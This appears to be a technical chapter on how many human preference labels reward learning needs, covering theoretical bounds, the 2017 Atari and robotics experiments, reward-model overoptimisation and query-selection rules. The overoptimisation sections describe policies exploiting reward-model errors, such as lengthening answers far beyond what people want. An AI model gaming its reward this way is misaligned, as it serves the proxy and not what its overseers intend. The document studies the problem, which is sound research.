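This is the problem of coverage. Suppose the robot's features are speed, jolts and distance from pedestrians, and that both clips in every query keep the same distance. The third entry of every $x_i$ is then zero, and the bound would hold for any learned weight on distance, however many labels the learner collected. If the clips differ in distance, but typically by a tenth as much as in the other features, learning that weight as accurately as the others takes a hundred times as many labels. The kitchen and garden tasks of the previous section had the same problem because no query linked the two groups.

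Poor coverage matters more once an agent maximises the reward. If a rater has compared some action only once and it won, the best-fitting weights may give it the highest reward because of that one noisy label. Zhu and colleagues construct cases where the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many labels it learns from. They address this with pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of actions that the data cover poorly. Under a coverage assumption, the regret of the pessimistic policy shrinks at the usual square-root rate.

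### Questions to the rater and steps in the environment

Query complexity is the number of questions the rater must answer, and sample complexity is the number of steps or episodes the agent must run in its environment. The two can differ greatly. The 2017 Atari agents, for example, used 5,500 queries and 50 million steps. An agent needs a great deal of experience to learn how its environment responds to its actions, but it doesn't need a rater to learn this.

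*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) completely separates exploration from asking for feedback. In the first phase, the agent explores without any reward except a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and stores what it sees. In the second, the learner chooses which stored state-action pairs to ask about. At each step, it adds the pair on which two response functions can disagree most while still roughly agreeing on the pairs already chosen. These choices don't depend on the rater's answers, so the rater can receive the whole list at once. The rater judges whether the action in each pair was good or bad. The learner fits a reward to these answers, and the agent plans with that reward and its stored experience.

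Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of queries is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H \cdot \dim^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The query bound depends on $H$, the number of steps in an episode, because the learner fits a separate reward for each step. The reward dimension, $\dim$, measures the complexity of the family of functions that could describe the rater's answers, and is at most of order $d$ for linear and logistic functions of $d$ features. The query bound doesn't depend on the permitted regret, $\varepsilon$, so it stays the same even if the policy must be ten times closer to the best one. The bound on the number of episodes in the environment still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

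This is possible because Kong and Yang assume that, for every state-action pair, the probability of the answer "good" differs from one half by more than $\Delta$. If the rater is right at least 80% of the time on every pair, $\Delta$ is 0.3. Kong and Yang also assume that the true reward is either 0 or 1. The learner then only has to find out whether each probability is above or below one half. Once it has, its reward is exactly right, and more labels can't improve it.

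Suppose the delivery robot's rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the question. The learner can still use bisection if it asks each question five times and takes the majority answer. It then needs 35 queries for 1% precision and has a 94% chance of getting every step right. Reaching 0.1% precision takes 50 queries. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a fixed number of repeats isn't enough, because the rater's answers approach 50/50 as $c$ approaches $w$, and each new step needs many more repeats than the last.

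The assumption is plausible for a task such as a backflip, which the robot either lands or doesn't. It is much less plausible for graded rewards, where some options will always be nearly as good as others. Kong and Yang extend the method to rewards with several evenly spaced levels, but that still rules out near-ties between levels. Unlike the rest of the field, they ask the rater to judge a single action in a single state, and few people could say whether one motor command in the middle of a flip was good.

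Even a query count that doesn't grow can be large. With 50 steps, a dimension of 10 and $\Delta = 0.3$, the formula gives about 56,000 queries before constants. In a small simulation, the method needed far fewer. It took about 70 queries to get within 0.02 of the best policy, compared with about 200 for a learner that didn't choose its queries. Getting within 0.01, with $\Delta = 0.05$, took about 150 queries and 2,000 environment steps. The count still seems to have been rising with accuracy over this range, which is consistent with the theorem because it gives only an upper bound.

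### Random exploration and optimal design

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work with comparisons of whole trajectories. They assume the Bradley-Terry model, a reward linear in known features, and a subroutine that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. Their basic algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ to the labels collected so far.
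2. Draw random weights from a bell-shaped distribution around $\hat\theta$, which is wide in directions that the queries have barely tested and narrow in the others.
3. Train a policy on the reward with those random weights.
4. Run this policy and the previous one, and ask the rater which of the two trajectories is better.

Ideally, the learner would find the policies whose comparison tests the most uncertain direction, but this problem is intractable even in small environments with known dynamics. The learner instead draws weights at random, which gives it a useful policy often enough. In each round, the draw has at least an 8.6% chance of being optimistic, meaning that it predicts at least as much improvement over the previous policy as any weights in the learner's confidence region would.

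A variant that draws its weights around zero, and so explores without trying to perform well as it learns, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after on the order of $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, again ignoring logarithms. The version above has total regret of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$ over $T$ rounds. The factor $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, so it measures how uninformative the most predictable query could be. It is 4 if every query is a toss-up, about 150 if total rewards can differ by 5, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. The total rewards of long trajectories can differ by a lot, so $\kappa$ can make both bounds very large.

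The basic algorithm asks a question in every round, and many of those questions are uninformative. A second version therefore works in batches. It tracks the determinant of the sum of the matrices $x_i x_i^\top$. This determinant grows as the queries test more directions. The learner collects trajectory pairs without asking about them until labelling them all would raise the determinant by a set factor (2 in the experiments). It then picks pairs one at a time, always taking the one that raises the determinant most, until it matches the determinant that labelling every pair would have given. Statisticians call this D-optimal design. The learner needs about $d \log T$ batches, and several raters can answer the queries in a batch at the same time.

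The batches increase the regret bound by only a constant factor, but the theory doesn't guarantee fewer queries. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite an earlier lower bound showing that, in the worst case, any method needs on the order of $T$ queries to keep its regret on the order of $\sqrt T$. The evidence for a reduction in queries comes from their experiments.

In those experiments, an agent learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart, and a simulated rater compared trajectories according to the task's built-in reward. Training lasted 30 rounds with five trajectory pairs in each, so no version used more than 150 queries. All versions came close to the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, and the one with optimal design performed best with the fewest queries. The agent trained on the true reward used 4,915,200 reward readings, but this comparison slightly overstates the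 method's advantage because a program supplies those readings automatically. The task is also simple, and the learner only had to find the weights on known features.

Still, 150 is far below the theoretical figure. For five features, $\kappa = 150$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ is nearly two million before constant factors. Bounds like this one are more useful for estimating how the number of comparisons grows than for estimating the number itself.

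Optimal design can waste labels because it chooses queries by how thoroughly they test each direction, even when the answer is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give an example with $d$ unrelated comparisons, where one has a small reward difference $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a difference of 1. A rule that always reduces the largest uncertainty needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to order every pair correctly, while a rule that stops asking about a pair once its order is clear needs $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 20 comparisons and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these expressions give 2,000 and 120 labels.

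### Policy-based and outcome-based guarantees

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave policy training to a subroutine. In *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) analyse policy training and queries together, for an algorithm that improves its policy in small steps. At the start of each training phase, the rater compares trajectories from the agent's past policies with trajectories from a fixed baseline policy. The learner fits a reward to the answers and then freezes it for $T$ rounds of policy improvement, which take many environment steps but no queries. Queries therefore make up only about $1/T$ of the samples.

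Du and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why so little human feedback is enough in practice. It does explain why there are few queries relative to trajectories. With the settings of their own experiment and $T = 50$, their formulas give 75,000 queries and 7.7 million trajectories, a ratio of about 1%. But the environment has 22 states and 5 actions, so the reward has only 110 unknown values, and 75,000 queries is nearly 700 for each value.

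Their regret bound also falls slowly. The part due to reward error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels per phase, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many at a square-root rate. The guarantee requires that comparisons with the baseline policy test all the relevant directions, which is another form of the coverage condition.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study feedback that arrives only at the end of an episode, either as a number or as a preference between two trajectories. In both cases, their algorithm needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}\, d H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ is the complexity of the function families that the learner uses, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small if a single dataset could cover everywhere the candidate policies go. The reward needn't be linear. This rate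 is better than the fourth root, but every pair of trajectories needs a label, so the method doesn't save queries relative to episodes. It also requires solving an optimisation problem that is hard in practice, whereas Du and colleagues could run their algorithm.

Two of Chen and colleagues' negative results matter more for practice. They construct a class of two-step tasks with known dynamics, in which rewards are non-linear functions of a weighted sum. A learner that sees the reward of each step needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while one that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. In such cases, asking about single steps, as Kong and Yang do, would avoid this exponential growth, which no choice of trajectories can remove.

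They also show that fitting a reward first and then using it to guide exploration can fail. A poorly fitted reward can keep the agent in a region where it never sees anything that would correct the error, no matter how many episodes it runs. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward and the agent's value estimates together, favoring optimistic combinations. The usual training loop fits the reward separately and has no such guarantee.

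### Deep networks and ambiguous labels

Most reward models today are deep networks, which learn their own features. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove a regret bound for them in a simpler setting, where the agent makes one choice per state and there are no sequences of actions. With a suitably sized network and $n$ comparisons, the regret shrinks roughly as

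$$n^{-\frac{s}{(d+2s)(3-2\alpha)}}.$$

In this formula, $d$ is the number of inputs to the network, $s$ measures how smooth the true reward is, and $\alpha$ describes how clear the preferences are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is close to 1 if the best action beats its rivals by a wide margin in nearly every state, and 0 if there is no such guarantee.

Without known features, with ten inputs and $s = 1$, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as many labels if preferences are as clear as possible, and about 69 billion times as many if nothing is known about their clarity. Clear preferences help because when the best action is far better than the others, a moderately wrong reward still ranks it first. Real networks surely do better than these figures on rewards with helpful structure.

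Luo and colleagues tested the effect of ambiguity by training networks on 16,384 simulated comparisons between two actions. They replaced the rater's probabilities in 10% to 80% of the comparisons with random values between 40% and 60%. Regret rose and varied more from run to run as the share of altered comparisons grew. They conclude that filtering out ambiguous samples may be necessary.

This seems to contradict Zhao and Jun, who advise asking about near-ties because the order of those pairs is still in doubt. The conflict arises partly because Zhao and Jun want every pair in the right order, while Luo and colleagues want low regret, and a mistake about a near-tie adds almost nothing to regret. The experiment also mixes up two kinds of ambiguity. When two options are almost equal, a rater's inconsistent answers correctly indicate that their rewards are close. The altered labels were inconsistent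 even where one action was much better, so they were misleading as well as noisy. The result is a good reason to remove careless answers but a weaker reason to avoid close comparisons.

### When the assumptions fail

Most of these results assume a correct preference model, several assume known features, and all assume a particular kind of noise. The square-root rate is fairly robust to the exact curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. Luo and colleagues' theorem, for example, covers Bradley-Terry, the probit model and models with ties. But the rate no longer holds when no reward can reproduce the preferences, as with the circular ones in the previous section, because part of the error remains however many labels the learner collects.

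Letting raters give richer answers can make the reward harder to fit. For raters who choose among four answers and a reward that has several dimensions, Drago and colleagues prove that the likelihood is non-convex for every model that meets their requirements. An algorithm can therefore stop at a poor fit that no small adjustment improves. This risk doesn't arise with an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry reward.

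If the feature list is incomplete, the counts that depend only on $d$ no longer apply. A robot whose features leave out engine noise can't learn that the rater dislikes it, and may attribute the dislike to speed if noise and speed are correlated. More labels will then only make it more confident in the wrong weight. Zhu and colleagues note that for language models, the features usually come from a pretrained network with its last layer removed, so assuming the list is complete means trusting that network to represent everything the rater cares about. Deep reward models relax this assumption but need more labels, as Luo and colleagues' exponent implies. The separation between queries and environment steps still holds, because an agent can explore without a rater.

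Noise that depends on the question is the least studied of these problems. Under Bradley-Terry, a rater's reliability depends only on the difference in total reward between the clips. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead gives each query its own attention weights, one per feature, and a weight of zero means that the rater ignored that feature when answering. Suppose two clips differ in speed, jolts and distance from pedestrians, but the rater looks only at speed. The matrix $\Sigma$ counts the query as a test of all three features, although the answer gives information only about speed. Optimal design would then overstate how well its queries cover the features, especially for comparisons between clips that differ in many features, which it tends to favour. The square-root rate can still hold for the features that raters attend to.

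The bounds also assume that errors are independent, so that repeating a question helps. People who misjudge a pair of clips once may well misjudge it every time, and then the majority vote in the 35-query bisection would not correct the error. Bisection is especially vulnerable to this because a wrong answer to the first question discards the half of the range that contains the true weight, and later questions never return to it. With 200 random queries, many of the other answers would contradict the mistake.

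## What happens when labels are cut

The bounds in the previous section are too loose to settle whether a walking robot needs 700 labels or 70,000. To find out, researchers train the same kind of agent on different numbers of labels and measure its true reward. In simulation, surprisingly few labels are often enough. When an agent trained on few labels does poorly, it may need more labels, or it may need labels on different comparisons.

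### Robots and Atari games in 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a two-legged walker move to the right, without giving them the true reward. For each task, some agents learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a simulated rater, which always chose the segment with the higher true reward, and another learned from 700 human labels. For comparison, they also trained agents directly on the true reward.

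With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than the true-reward agents. The true reward isn't always the easiest to learn from. Christiano and colleagues suggest that, with the learned reward, agents also got credit for behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so they received useful signals earlier.

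Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, so in the worst case 700 human labels were as useful as 350 simulated ones. The exception was the four-legged Ant, where the agent trained on human labels clearly outperformed the one trained on simulated labels. The Ant raters were told to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to help. The results with human labels come from a single run per task, compared with five for the others, and on two tasks the rater was one of the researchers.

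The true rewards in these tasks were easy to learn because they were simple formulas in distances, positions and velocities. On seven Atari games, the reward model had to learn from raw images, and human raters gave 5,500 labels per game. With 3,300 simulated labels, agents matched or came close to true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents with simulated labels got near that level but learned more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never reached it. Human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

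Qbert and Enduro were exceptions. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On Enduro, a racing game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes other cars, so the true reward gives it little to learn from. The raters favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better than the one trained on the true reward.

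Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari agent cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion depends on cheap raters and tasks that anyone can judge.

### What the ablations changed

They then changed the method one part at a time, using 700 simulated labels per robotics task and about 5,500 per Atari game. Of these changes, collecting all the labels at the start most weakened the argument about label counts. The agents did poorly with about the same number of labels because the reward model had learned only part of the true reward. One result was the endless Pong rallies.

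Another change was to pick queries at random. The full method used ensemble disagreement, which meant training three reward models and choosing the pairs for which their predictions of the winner differed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred one based on the expected value of the answer.

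Replacing clips with single frames on the robotics tasks also hurt results, and matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips gave the model more information per clip but less per frame. Raters need some time to understand any clip, however short, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time began to grow in proportion to length.

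In the last change, the simulated rater gave the exact total reward of each segment instead of a comparison. Exact totals contain far more information, but comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. This is probably because the size of the rewards varies enormously there, which makes it harder for a network to predict exact totals than to predict which segment wins. On Atari, where the rewards were clipped to a narrow range, neither kind of label was consistently better. A label that contains more information is therefore not necessarily more useful, because the model may not be able to use that information well.

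### How a shortage of labels becomes bad behaviour

A reward network can have thousands of adjustable weights, and many settings of them will reproduce a few hundred labels. Some of these settings overfit, meaning that they rely on coincidences, such as the preferred clips happening to start further to the left. Christiano and colleagues limited overfitting by training each network on a random resample of the labels, holding out about 37% of the data, and penalising large weights. They adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

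Overfitting would do limited harm if the agent behaved as it did when the labels were collected. But the agent changes its behaviour to raise the learned reward, and one way to raise it is to find behaviour that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple version of this. The learned reward is the true reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both follow bell curves. If an agent picks behaviour whose learned reward is some amount above average, the share of that amount which is real is, on average,

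$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If 400 labels leave errors that vary as much as the true reward does, half of any apparent improvement is real. If the variance of the error is also inversely proportional to the number of labels, as in the simple cases of the previous section, only 20% of the apparent improvement is real with 100 labels, and 80% is real with 1,600.

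In this model, more optimisation always increases the true reward, but by less than the learned reward indicates. With real agents, the true reward can rise at first and then fall as optimisation continues, which is called reward over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to behaviour outside the range of the labels, where the learned reward no longer matches the true one. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers well beyond what anyone wants.

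### Over-optimisation and the number of labels

Measuring this with human raters would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled pairs of answers from a language model, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised the language model against one of them and checked the results with the gold model.

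They measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the original one by $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. Under best-of-$N$ sampling, the gold reward follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon errors reverse the rise. The reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then declines. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$, and the decline is slower.

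Gao and colleagues found that more labels gave a higher gold reward and less over-optimisation, but they couldn't find a clean formula linking $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the number of labels. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them barely raised the gold reward. Above that, all of them improved with more labels, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

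The models trained on small datasets were limited by too few labels rather than too few training steps. Gao and colleagues tested this by training some models four times on the same 2,000 comparisons and others once on 8,000 different ones. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 to 0.655. The extra passes didn't improve the gold reward, while the new comparisons improved it substantially.

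The threshold of 2,000 is not a general constant. Gao and colleagues mention that larger models did not pass it with fewer labels, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and may have been a quirk of their set-up. The labels in this experiment always matched the gold model's scores, so it couldn't detect the further over-optimisation that would come from any gap between what human raters choose and what they actually want.

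### What later work changed

The missing formula for label counts arrived in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain in true reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original policy, which is $d^2$ in the notation above. The cap on the gain comes from whichever of the two is smaller.

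The logarithm comes from how slowly the best answer improves as more answers are compared. In the theoretical model, comparisons can only help a policy find good answers among those compared, and $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ answers. If the true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ above the average. Bradley-Terry noise in the labels lowers the gain that the construction guarantees, but doesn't change the form of the law.

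They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they varied the number of candidate answers up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for $\sqrt M$ and 57% for $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. The data show that returns diminish steeply, but for the smallest model they hardly distinguish between these two forms. With the larger reward models and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better in tests.

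On the fitted curve, about 10,000 labels are enough for half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000. A developer who cut the largest dataset by 97% would therefore keep half of what it added. That figure calls for caution because Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a real project can't do. They also trained each reward model for one pass in batches of 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset gave a single update and the largest gave 500. Training time therefore varied along with label count, and the experiment had no equivalent of Gao and colleagues' test with repeated labels.

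The law also implies that anyone with few labels should optimise less. For best-of-$N$ sampling, $K$ is roughly $\log N$, and the theory puts the useful number of candidates between proportional to $\sqrt M$ and proportional to $M$. With a hundredth of the labels, the best answer should be chosen from between a tenth and a hundredth as many candidates. Beyond that point, adding candidates makes it more likely that the chosen answer is one the reward model overrates, and adds little true reward.

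*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models into an ensemble reduced the problem. In its experiments, the gain from an ensemble added to the gain from more labels, so an ensemble can make up for some missing labels, though it requires more computing.

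Spreading the labels over training also helps. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected labels on 1,000 prompts in each of four rounds, always on the current policy's answers. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but for most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Gao and colleagues had predicted something like this. By their formula, splitting the same total movement into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final reward, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. By the last round, though, that model had four times as many labels as one trained on the newest round alone, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit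 came from mixing rounds rather than from having more labels.

In robotics, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) also reports a gradual decline in performance on a simulated walker as the researchers removed comparisons. Its method learns a representation of the environment without any reward and then adapts it to a fixed set of preferences. Because the method starts with useful features, it has less to learn from the labels. With fewer than 500 comparisons, it performed slightly worse than a competing method, but never by more than 10%.

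### Regularising the reward and the policy

Another approach is to make a learner with few labels more cautious. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this in both the reward model and the policy.

The problem in the reward model comes from the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label keeps falling however far the preferred segment's total reward moves ahead of the other's. Training therefore keeps pushing the totals apart, even if the rater saw only a slight difference. The 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed doesn't stop this. When many labels overlap, other answers limit the gap, but with 100 labels, few answers have this effect.

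STAR replaces the target of 1 for the preferred segment by $1-\varepsilon$, and the target of 0 for the other by $\varepsilon$. The loss for a single label then has its minimum at a gap of

$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 2.9 for the default $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. Once the gap is wider than that, training narrows it.

Smoothing introduces an error of its own. If a rater prefers one segment 99% of the time, then with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the model learns a probability of about 94%, however many labels it has. The method should therefore need less smoothing as labels accumulate. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues found that a small $\varepsilon$ worked best for tasks with 1,000 or 4,000 labels and a larger one for tasks with 100.

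The second change is to the agent's value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action. Ordinary training picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state, even if the agent has never tried it there. Estimates are least reliable for untried actions, so the agent tends to pick overestimated ones and then base further estimates on them. STAR trains a second value function that considers only actions in the agent's recorded experience, and penalises the policy for moving away from the actions with the highest value under this more cautious estimate. On a simulated running robot, STAR's value estimates were 7% too high, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods.

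Bai and colleagues tested STAR on six simulated tasks, three with 100 labels each and the others with 200, 1,000 and 4,000. On average, STAR reached 94% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 70% for the best earlier method.

| Task (labels) | Full STAR | Without reward smoothing | Without policy penalty | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run (100), return | 714 | 609 | 580 | 492 |
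| Window Open (100), success | 65% | 50% | 41% | 10% |
| Sweep Into (4,000), success | 81% | 60% | 51% | 42% |

On all three tasks, removing the policy penalty hurt more than removing the smoothing. Much of the damage from scarce labels therefore seems to come from how the agent uses the reward, and that part can be reduced without improving reward fit. But the penalty can't correct a reward that is wrong about behaviour in the agent's own records, because the cautious value function still uses the learned reward.

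The simulated rater in these tests never made a mistake, unlike a real person. Bai and colleagues also trained agents on recorded trajectories with 100 to 1,000 labels from real people, and STAR's advantage was smaller there. On four maze tasks STAR averaged 58.7, against 55.9 for the best competing preference method and 58.8 for a method with the true reward. On four robot-arm tasks a competitor averaged 79.3 and STAR 77.0. Bai and colleagues also taught simulated robots four new skills with 50 human queries each, including a backflip, for which Christiano and colleagues had used 900. They show the four skills on video but don't measure their quality, so the two query counts don't establish an eighteenfold saving.

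### Errors that more labels leave in place

All of these remedies assume that the labels contain the right information but too little of it. That assumption fails in the colour-swap tests by Hwang and colleagues. In another set of these tests, a simulated robot arm had to either pick up the larger of two cubes or place it in a bin. During training, the larger cube was always red in the pick-up task and always blue in the bin task.

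The experiment varied the number of queries from 200 to 2,000 per task and measured accuracy on the swapped comparisons. The standard model used only the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two models also received a reason with each label, such as "the cube is larger".

| Task and reward model | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, standard | 57% | 63% | 60% | 69% |
| Picking, reason as an extra training target | 54% | 61% | 62% | 76% |
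| Picking, ReCouPLe | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| Placing, standard | 67% | 76% | 82% | 77% |
| Placing, reason as an extra training target | 73% | 72% | 80% | 76% |
| Placing, ReCouPLe | 75% | 85% | 94% | 92% |

Hwang and colleagues describe the first two models as hitting a ceiling. That seems right for placing, where neither improved after 1,000 queries, but "slow progress" would be a fairer description for picking, where both were still improving at 2,000. Averaged over the two tasks, the standard model with 2,000 queries (73%) was still no better than ReCouPLe with 200 (74%). With the original colours and 1,000 queries, the standard model was right 95% of the time on picking and every time on placing, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown almost nothing wrong.

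ReCouPLe uses the reason for a preference to limit what the reward model learns from the label. A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the method splits its representation of each trajectory into one part parallel to this vector and one perpendicular to it. In the version shown in the table, training requires the parallel part to explain the preference and the perpendicular part to give both trajectories the same reward. Colour can then affect the comparison only if it gets into the part that represents size. A looser version, which lets the perpendicular part give the two trajectories different rewards, did worse on picking, with 79% at 2,000 queries. People needn't give a reason for every label. With reasons for only a quarter of 1,000 labels, accuracy was 78% on picking and 94% on placing.

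More varied queries would also have solved the problem. When colour and size always go together, even two thousand queries cannot separate them, but a few comparisons between a large blue cube and a small red one would. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) makes a similar point with labels that give the reward of a state directly. It tested every possible choice of states to label in two small environments, at budgets of 20%, 40% and 60%, and found that some choices led to much better policies than others at the same budget.

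The model can also be at fault when the labels are good. The reward network may be too small, or there may be no set of scores that reproduces the rater's preferences, as with the circular preferences discussed earlier. The 2017 experiments with Qbert show how to narrow down the cause. Simulated labels eventually brought the agent close to true-reward performance, so the network could represent an adequate reward. The same method never got past the first level with 5,500 human labels. This suggests that the problem was in the human labels, because of what the raters could see in a short clip, how consistent they were, or when their answers arrived.

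Most projects have no perfect simulated rater to compare with, but they can check whether they need more labels by retraining the reward model on half of the ones they have. If accuracy drops sharply, more labels of the same kind will probably help. If it hardly changes, the money is better spent on different queries or a different model. Training a larger network on the existing labels is a cheap first test of which to change. Accuracy has to be measured on comparisons from situations that the agent will meet.

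## Choosing the comparison that teaches the most

To pick better queries, a learner has to score each one before a rater answers it. It usually keeps many candidate rewards that fit the labels so far and compares their predictions. If all the candidates predict that the rater will choose the first clip, getting that answer adds almost no information, but if half of them predict the second clip, either answer is evidence against half of the candidates.

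Researchers have turned this idea into several selection rules. The rules look similar, but some can give their highest score to a query that gives the learner no new information.

### Four selection rules

Take $M$ equally likely candidate rewards. For a given query, let $p_i$ be the probability, according to candidate $i$, that the rater prefers the first segment, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these probabilities. The uncertainty in an answer that has probability $p$ is its entropy,

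$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit for a toss-up and 0 for a certain answer. Four common rules then score the query as follows, and the learner asks the query with the highest score.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | $H(\bar p)$ |
| Ensemble disagreement | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$ |
| Volume removal | $\min(\bar p,\ 1-\bar p)$ |
| Information gain | $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i H(p_i)$ |

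Predictive entropy is high when the learner can't predict the answer. Ensemble disagreement, the rule used in the 2017 experiments, is the variance of the candidates' predictions.

Volume removal comes from Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Each candidate has a weight, and the weights start out adding up to 1. When an answer arrives, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate had given to that answer. The total shrinks, and the amount lost is the volume removed. Since the learner doesn't know which answer it will get, it looks for the query that removes the most volume in the worse of the two cases. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write this as

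$$\max_{\text{query}}\ \min\{\mathbb{E}[1-P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}[1-P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid w)]\},$$

where $w$ stands for the reward's weights and the average runs over the candidates. Under Bradley-Terry the two probabilities add up to 1, which gives the simpler form in the table. That form depends only on $\bar p$ and peaks at one half, exactly as entropy does. For queries with two options, volume removal and predictive entropy therefore rank every query in the same order.

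In a driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues found that their algorithm reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their queries.

Information gain is the expected drop in uncertainty about the reward from hearing the answer $y$. It can take two equivalent forms:

$$H(w) - \mathbb{E}_y[H(w \mid y)] = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(y \mid w)].$$

The left side is the quantity we want, but computing it means updating the belief about the reward for every possible answer. The right side can be computed from the candidates' predictions alone. Its first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and its second is the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the true reward, because the rater finds the choice hard.

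### Two rewards and two queries

A learner might have two equally likely candidate rewards. For query A, one candidate predicts a 0.9 probability that the rater prefers the first clip, and the other predicts 0.1. For query B, both predict 0.5, as they would if the two clips were identical.

| Rule | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
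| Ensemble disagreement | 0.16 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0.53 bit | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 for both queries, so entropy and volume removal score them equally. But if the rater picks the first clip in query A, the learner's confidence in the first candidate rises from 50% to 90%. After query B it stays at 50% whichever clip the rater picks, because every candidate predicts a 50% chance of either choice.

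Volume removal doesn't capture this because it measures how much weight an answer removes, not which candidate loses it. An answer to either query removes half the total weight. Query A reduces the weights from 0.5 each to 0.45 and 0.05, while query B reduces them to 0.25 each, which leaves the candidates as evenly matched as before.
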